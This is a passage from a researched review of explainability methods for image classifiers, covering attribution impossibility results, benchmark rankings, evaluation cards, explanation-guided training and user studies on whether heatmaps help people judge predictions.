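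The theorem requires models whose output can vary freely between the baseline and the photograph, as B's does. It shows that misleading models exist, but not that training usually produces them. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM or RISE, whose scores do not add up to a change in output, though that is no evidence that they do better. It also concerns the network's behaviour near the photograph. In the example, the score of 0.5 correctly describes what happens if the snow goes completely black. A user who wants to know about slightly brighter snow can brighten it and run the network again.

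*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds to Bilodeau and colleagues with a different impossibility result rather than a rebuttal. It objects that their result relies on complicated functions and offers no clear way forward, and argues that scoring features separately already fails on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if it detects both the ears and the muzzle. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, but two separate scores of 1 would predict a fall of 2. A single score of 1 for the pair is correct. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore proposes networks that attribute their predictions to groups of features, though someone still has to understand why the features in a group belong together.

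*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of correlated features across equally good models. If huskies and snow always appear together in training, one network may rely on the dog and another on the snow. A single ranking is then wrong for one of them, and separate rankings change from network to network. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the order undecided. A computer checked the proof, so a logical error is unlikely, but the paper's formulas for how uneven the scores become cover decision-tree ensembles and a linear method, not image networks. The instability is a problem mainly for someone who wants to learn about huskies in general, because a heatmap of one network should change when the network is replaced.

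### The benchmark and the evaluation card of 2026

At XAI4CV 2026, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and CLIP's image encoder, which has the same architecture as the transformer but different training. They used ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, and ranked the methods on six measures, none of which has a known answer. These are some average ranks, where 1 is best and a method placed at random would average 6:

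| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT, ImageNet | ViT, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Sliding square | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| Plain gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 5.83 | 4.50 |

Grad-CAM was the best of the 11 methods for ResNet-50 on ImageNet but the worst for the same network on CT scans. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the transformer and the sliding square on CLIP. But SmoothGrad's average rank was about 4.6, not far from the middle rank of 6. Kowsar and colleagues turn the results into a guide for choosing a method, which seems premature with margins this small. The results better support their warning to check a method on the network and images at hand.

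Several details also call for caution. The paper's text gives Grad-CAM a rank of 3.33 for the transformer on ImageNet, while its table gives 2.17. The paper also attributes the sliding square's sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50 to the absence of random draws in the procedure. That cannot be the reason, because sensitivity compares the maps of two slightly different images, and the same procedure scored 0.467 on the transformer.

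Kowsar and colleagues found that infidelity, which compares the scores with actual changes in output, differed little between methods, whereas sensitivity varied widely. They conclude that the methods differ mainly in stability. However, they had rescaled every heatmap from 0 to 1, which removes the size and sign of the scores that infidelity is supposed to check. For the function 2x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (2, −1) and correctly predicts that raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. After rescaling, it becomes (1, 0) and predicts no change. The rescaling may therefore partly explain the similar infidelity values.

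Such problems are easier to spot when researchers state what a measure assumes. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, from the same workshop, Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every new measure come with a short standard form. They reviewed 11 surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found that researchers often introduce measures without naming the property they are meant to capture, and rarely discuss why measures disagree. One of those surveys counted close to a hundred measures, some with the same name but different definitions.

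The card records the property being measured, the assumptions, the evidence that the measure works, the cases in which it fails, and how a method could score well without giving better explanations. It also records which measure takes priority when measures conflict. In their example card for the deletion score, Gipiškis and Kurasova give deletion priority over insertion when the user needs to know which features are necessary, as in a safety audit. The card would make hidden choices visible, such as setting negative relevance to zero, but it doesn't determine which property matters.

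The sample card also shows how easily such choices are overlooked. It includes a warning that a method could achieve a "high" deletion score by damaging the picture. But damage makes the class score collapse, which gives a low area under the curve, and a low area counts as good. The form has no field for whether higher or lower is better.

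## Using explanations to correct networks and help people, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 on, some workshop papers used explanations to make networks more accurate, and others measured whether explanations helped people. An engineer might find a fault using a heatmap that scores poorly on a benchmark, while a faithful heatmap doesn't help a doctor who can't read it. Higher accuracy is evidence that an explanation was faithful only if an unfaithful explanation would have raised it less.

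### Guided Zoom

When a network confuses similar classes, the right answer is often among its top few guesses. A ResNet-101 named the right breed first for 86.9% of test photographs in the Stanford Dogs dataset, and the right breed was in the top five for 98.9%. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2019), in *Are CNN Predictions based on Reasonable Evidence?*, a four-page CVPR workshop paper, tried to choose better among these guesses by checking the evidence for each one. Their longer paper, *Guided Zoom* (2019), gives the procedure:

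1. For each training photograph that the network classifies correctly, make a heatmap for the right class and cut out a patch of 150 by 150 pixels around its highest point.
2. Black out a smaller square at that point and repeat, up to twice, as long as the network still classifies the photograph correctly.
3. Train a second network to name the class from these patches alone.
4. For a new photograph, make heatmaps for each of the first network's top three or five classes, cut out three patches per class and run the second network on them.

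Each candidate class c then gets the score

0.4 p(c) + 0.3 e₀(c) + 0.2 e₁(c) + 0.1 e₂(c)

where p(c) is the first network's probability for the class, and e₀, e₁ and e₂ are the second network's probabilities for the three patches. Suppose the first network gives "wolf" 0.5 and "husky" 0.45. If the wolf patches get 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 for "wolf", and the husky patches get 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for "husky", the totals are 0.39 and 0.59, and the answer changes to "husky".

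These are the accuracies with five candidate classes, in per cent. MA-CNN is a network that already examines several parts of each image:

| First network and dataset | Alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, birds | 82.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-101, dogs | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| ResNet-101, aircraft | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| MA-CNN, birds | 86.5 | 87.7 |
| MA-CNN, aircraft | 89.9 | 90.7 |

The gains are consistent but are weak evidence that the heatmaps were faithful. Guided Zoom adds a second trained network and enlarged views of details, either of which could raise accuracy by itself. Bargal and colleagues do not compare their patches with patches from random positions or the centre of the photograph, a comparison that would show how much the heatmaps contributed.

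They define the right reasons for a prediction as those that match the reasons behind correct predictions in training. If the first network recognises huskies by snow and the heatmaps are faithful, many of the husky patches will show snow, and the second network will learn to accept snow as evidence. An unfaithful method that always marked the dog's head might work better.

### Heatmaps as part of training

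Researchers have also used heatmaps during training to change what a network relies on. In a paper from the 2019 CVPR workshop, Yang, Wu and colleagues used Grad-CAM to direct a network's attention when it classified facial attributes.

A common way to correct a network using explanations is to add a penalty to the training loss for heat outside a chosen region. If 60% of the heat in a smile classifier's heatmap is on the hair, the penalty might be 0.6. Training can lower the penalty by making the network rely less on the hair, but it can also change the heatmap while the network still relies on it. Heo, Joo and Moon's ICCV poster on fooling interpretations showed that such a mismatch is possible. After this kind of training, a heatmap in the right place is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Changing the hair in the photograph and measuring the smile score would be a better test.

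Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, covered parts of the training photographs. Networks tend to learn the most obvious evidence, such as a cat's face, and neglect the rest of the animal. Hiding the face in some copies of a photograph should force the network to learn other evidence too. Each photograph in a training batch appeared twice, once complete and once with some areas replaced by the average colour.

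They compared two ways of choosing what to cover. The random version divided the photograph into a 4-by-4 grid and hid each cell with a fixed probability. The guided version used a gradient-based heatmap to find the most important square of 56 by 56 pixels, moved it slightly at random and covered it. These are the best accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | VGG16 with batch normalisation | VGG16 | AlexNet |
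|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete copies | 76.40 | 74.95 | 72.37 | 57.34 |
| One copy covered at random | 77.02 | 75.02 | 72.41 | 57.36 |
| One copy covered by heatmap | 76.57 | 75.06 | 72.48 | 57.42 |

Only the random version on ResNet-50 made a clear difference. The heatmap version was ahead on the other three networks, but by at most 0.07 points, about the typical variation between runs, and each figure is the best of several settings. Neither covering 6% of the image with the heatmap's help nor covering 50% at random did much for VGG16 with batch normalisation, though Fong and Vedaldi note that the first did as much as the second.

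The most direct comparison is between random and heatmap-guided placement of one square of the same size. ResNet-50 reached 76.72% accuracy with a randomly placed square and 76.57% with the best heatmap-guided square, each in a single run. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that ResNet-50 needs larger covered areas than their guided version allowed. Using heatmaps to place the square did not improve on random placement for this network, but that doesn't show the heatmaps were unfaithful.

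Even the gain from random covering depended on how the batches were made. With four differently cropped copies of each photograph in a batch, ResNet-50 reached 77.71% without covering and 77.82% with it.

### Painting over shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but has nothing to do with the task, like the letters printed on the chest X-rays that iGOS++ found. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) placed a second network, called a lens, in front of a network that was learning from unlabelled images by solving artificial puzzles. The lens retouches each image x into x̃ and trains to minimise

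−L + λ‖x − x̃‖²

where L is the main network's loss on the puzzle. The lens therefore makes the puzzle harder while changing the image as little as possible.

The second term favours changes to small features. Suppose removing a logo changes 400 pixel values by 0.5 each, and removing a husky changes 15,000 by the same amount. The squared changes add up to 100 for the logo and 3,750 for the husky, so with λ = 0.001 the penalties are 0.1 and 3.75. If either removal raises the main network's loss by 2, only removing the logo improves the lens's objective.

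*Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), which Müller, Jacobs and colleagues presented at XAI4CV 2023, applies a similar design to networks that learn from labels. The classifier trains on the altered images, so it has to learn to use other evidence.

The lens learns from the main network's loss, so what it removes is better evidence of what the network used than most heatmaps are. If accuracy then rises on new images without the logo, the logo was probably misleading the original network. But the loss does not distinguish a logo from a small feature that belongs to the task, such as the colour of a bird's eye, and removing that feature could make the classifier worse. The method is also unlikely to remove snow that fills half the photograph, because the penalty for such a large change would be too high.

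### Conversation and agreement with people

With a fixed heatmap, people can't ask follow-up questions, such as whether the label would still be "husky" without the snow. Two papers by Akula and colleagues at the 2019 CVPR workshop, *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* and *Explainable AI as Collaborative Task Solving*, treated explanation as a dialogue. Dialogue lets people ask about what they find unclear, but a fluent answer can still be wrong about the network. A system could check its answer about the snow by removing the snow from the image and running the network again.

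*Shared Interest* introduced measures of how closely a network's heatmaps match the regions people have marked as important. Users can sort thousands of images by these measures instead of inspecting a few. The paper also identified eight recurring patterns in how networks behave.

A single overlap score can hide such patterns. Suppose a person marks a husky that covers 300 cells of a grid. One heatmap highlights 60 cells, all on the dog's head, so its intersection over union is 60/300, or 0.2. Another highlights 300 cells, 100 on the dog and 200 on the snow, for a score of 100/500, also 0.2. The first heatmap suggests that the network used only part of the dog, while the second suggests that it also used the background.

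*Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, XAI4CV 2023) studied this agreement between heatmaps and people's marks across network architectures and heatmap methods. Varying both is important because a transformer's heatmap may match people's marks better than a convolutional network's, but only because the heatmap method suits transformers. Even high agreement is evidence only that a heatmap looks plausible to people.

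Another way to measure alignment is to ask people to predict what a network will do. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* tested features that sparse autoencoders had found in vision transformers. Participants saw pictures of what activated a feature, then predicted where it would respond in a new image. Features from self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than those from models trained with labels. Features tended to be easier to predict in models that grouped images into broad categories as people do, but not in models that matched people's judgements of fine visual similarity. This test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than overlap does, because it compares participants' predictions with the network's actual response.

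### HIVE: can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge an image classifier's predictions. They ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 50 participants each. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

The studies compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, three models that are interpretable by design. BagNet scores small regions of the image separately for each class, shows the scores as a heatmap and predicts the class with the highest total. All four methods explained classifiers of bird species, and the two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, also explained ImageNet classifiers. Participants did not see the names of the classes, so they could not answer from their own knowledge of birds.

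There were two main tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. These are the results for birds, in per cent:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class chosen, network correct | Right class chosen, network wrong |
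|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | – |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With Grad-CAM, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, someone who accepted and rejected them at these rates would be right only 52.6% of the time.

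Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. People did trust wrong predictions, but the results don't show that the explanations caused it, because no group saw predictions without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because, without class names, its members would have had nothing to judge by. A group that saw class names but no explanations might have been just as trusting.

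The last column of the table can also mislead. When the network is wrong, its evidence for the wrong class is stronger than its evidence for the right one, so a faithful explanation may point people to the wrong class. Another task avoids this problem by asking participants which class the network predicted. With Grad-CAM, they were right 69.2% of the time when the network was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 50.4% and 30.0%.

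BagNet's result is more revealing because its heatmaps contain the values it adds up to choose a class. Participants only had to find the map with the highest total to name the network's prediction, but the four maps often looked alike. People may therefore be unable to tell what a network did even from a faithful explanation.

On ImageNet, where participants could have recognised the objects, telling them the correct class did not help. Accuracy with Grad-CAM on correct predictions fell from 51.2% to 49.2%. The researchers suggest that the class name led people to prefer heatmaps that covered the object well. Standard measures of how well a heatmap locates the object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence.

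For the prototype models, participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was statistically significant. The p-values are consistent with about ten data points, which are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so the evidence of a mismatch is stronger for ProtoTree.

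*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not show prototype models as they work. HIVE sorted prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, while many of these models compare an image with all prototypes and use the scores to decide. The paper also argues that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The first objection is fair, but HIVE simplified the ProtoTree explanation because pilot participants found the full version, with up to ten decisions, overwhelming. The study therefore asked participants to make only the last two decisions. The need for a simpler version is also evidence about how useful the full explanation is.

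Participants still wanted explanations. They said they would switch to a model without them only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. These are stated preferences, and the accuracy results suggest that people may have been willing to give up model accuracy for help they did not get. The researchers note that the participants were not bird experts and that the tasks were far from real use.

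### Letting people choose where the network looks

People may judge predictions poorly because they can't experiment with the network. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (XAI4CV 2024), using CHM-Corr, a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with patches of similar training images.

In the static version, people saw the predicted species and five training images with the matching patches marked. In the interactive version, they could also choose which cells of a 7-by-7 grid the classifier used and see how the prediction changed. In one example, the classifier misclassified a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only the body, but classified it correctly when the user added the beak.

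Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise, mostly graduate students, made 1,400 decisions to accept or reject the original prediction. Half of the 600 photographs were ones the classifier had got wrong. These are the shares of correct decisions, in per cent:

| Original prediction | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85.21 | 86.79 |
| Wrong | 60.13 | 59.39 |
| All | 72.68 | 73.57 |

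The difference of 0.89 points was not statistically significant, but the study was small and the scores varied widely. Even if each set of 20 decisions is treated as independent, the results are compatible with a true improvement of six points. The study therefore does not support the common belief that interaction helps, but it does not rule out a useful effect.

The results suggest that interaction can mislead users when it leaves a wrong prediction unchanged. Users rejected the original wrong prediction only 52.55% of the time when it stayed the same after they changed the selected patches, compared with 65.43% when the new prediction was the correct species. They seem to have taken a stable prediction as a sign that it was right, although a network can be consistently wrong. Nguyen and colleagues add that the birds were usually centred and easy to see, so the classifier was often already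 using the right patches. Interaction might help more with cluttered scenes.

### Debugging by experts

The strongest argument for these methods is that experts can use them to find faults without having to trust them. An engineer who sees a heatmap highlight the letters on an X-ray can test directly whether the letters affect the network's prediction, as the iGOS++ paper did, and the result does not depend on the heatmap being right. A misleading heatmap wastes some of the engineer's time, but someone who must accept or reject a single diagnosis may have no way to check it.

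Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, a paper from XAI4CV 2026, studied how experts work when they can check an explanation immediately. Their tool, SemanticLens, uses a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's representation of an image into features. It ranks them by activation × gradient and shows example images for each. A slider m then changes a feature's activation from a to

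a′ = a(1 + m)

so −1 removes the feature and 1 doubles it. In one example, a feature labelled "woman" had an activation of 3.3 and an attribution of 7.1 for "nurse". If the score were linear in this feature, removing it would lower the score by 7.1. The user can move the slider and see what actually happens.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers each spent about 40 minutes on two known faults. In the first, text in the picture misled CLIP. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards lower-status professions. Participants first saw only the explanations, then also got the sliders. All eight corrected both faults. Based on the individual results, they needed an average of 2.1 attempts for the first fault and 1.5 for the second, although the table's bottom row gives 1.3 for the second.

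After using the sliders, six of the eight participants based their trust on how the model had responded, not only on whether the explanation made sense. That is a better basis for trust, but participants could correct the answer without understanding the fault. One fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without recognising it or finding the feature responsible. The tool ranks features by how much they support the wrong answer, so removing the top ones tends to lower that answer's score whatever the features represent.

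The tasks were also easy, because the tool displayed the correct label and the text and the change of gender were easy to see. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that a success rate of 100% makes it impossible to measure how much the tool helped, and that people may have changed their reasoning simply through practice, because the sliders always came second. Only one participant understood what the slider did.

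Three participants warned that correcting one image does not correct the model, and three warned that changing one feature might affect others. An engineer who removes the "woman" feature to correct one prediction would have to test the altered model on many photographs to learn whether it now makes fewer mistakes or only different ones. Some faults will have no suitable slider. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10–15% of the autoencoder features in CLIP could be steered to meaningful effect.
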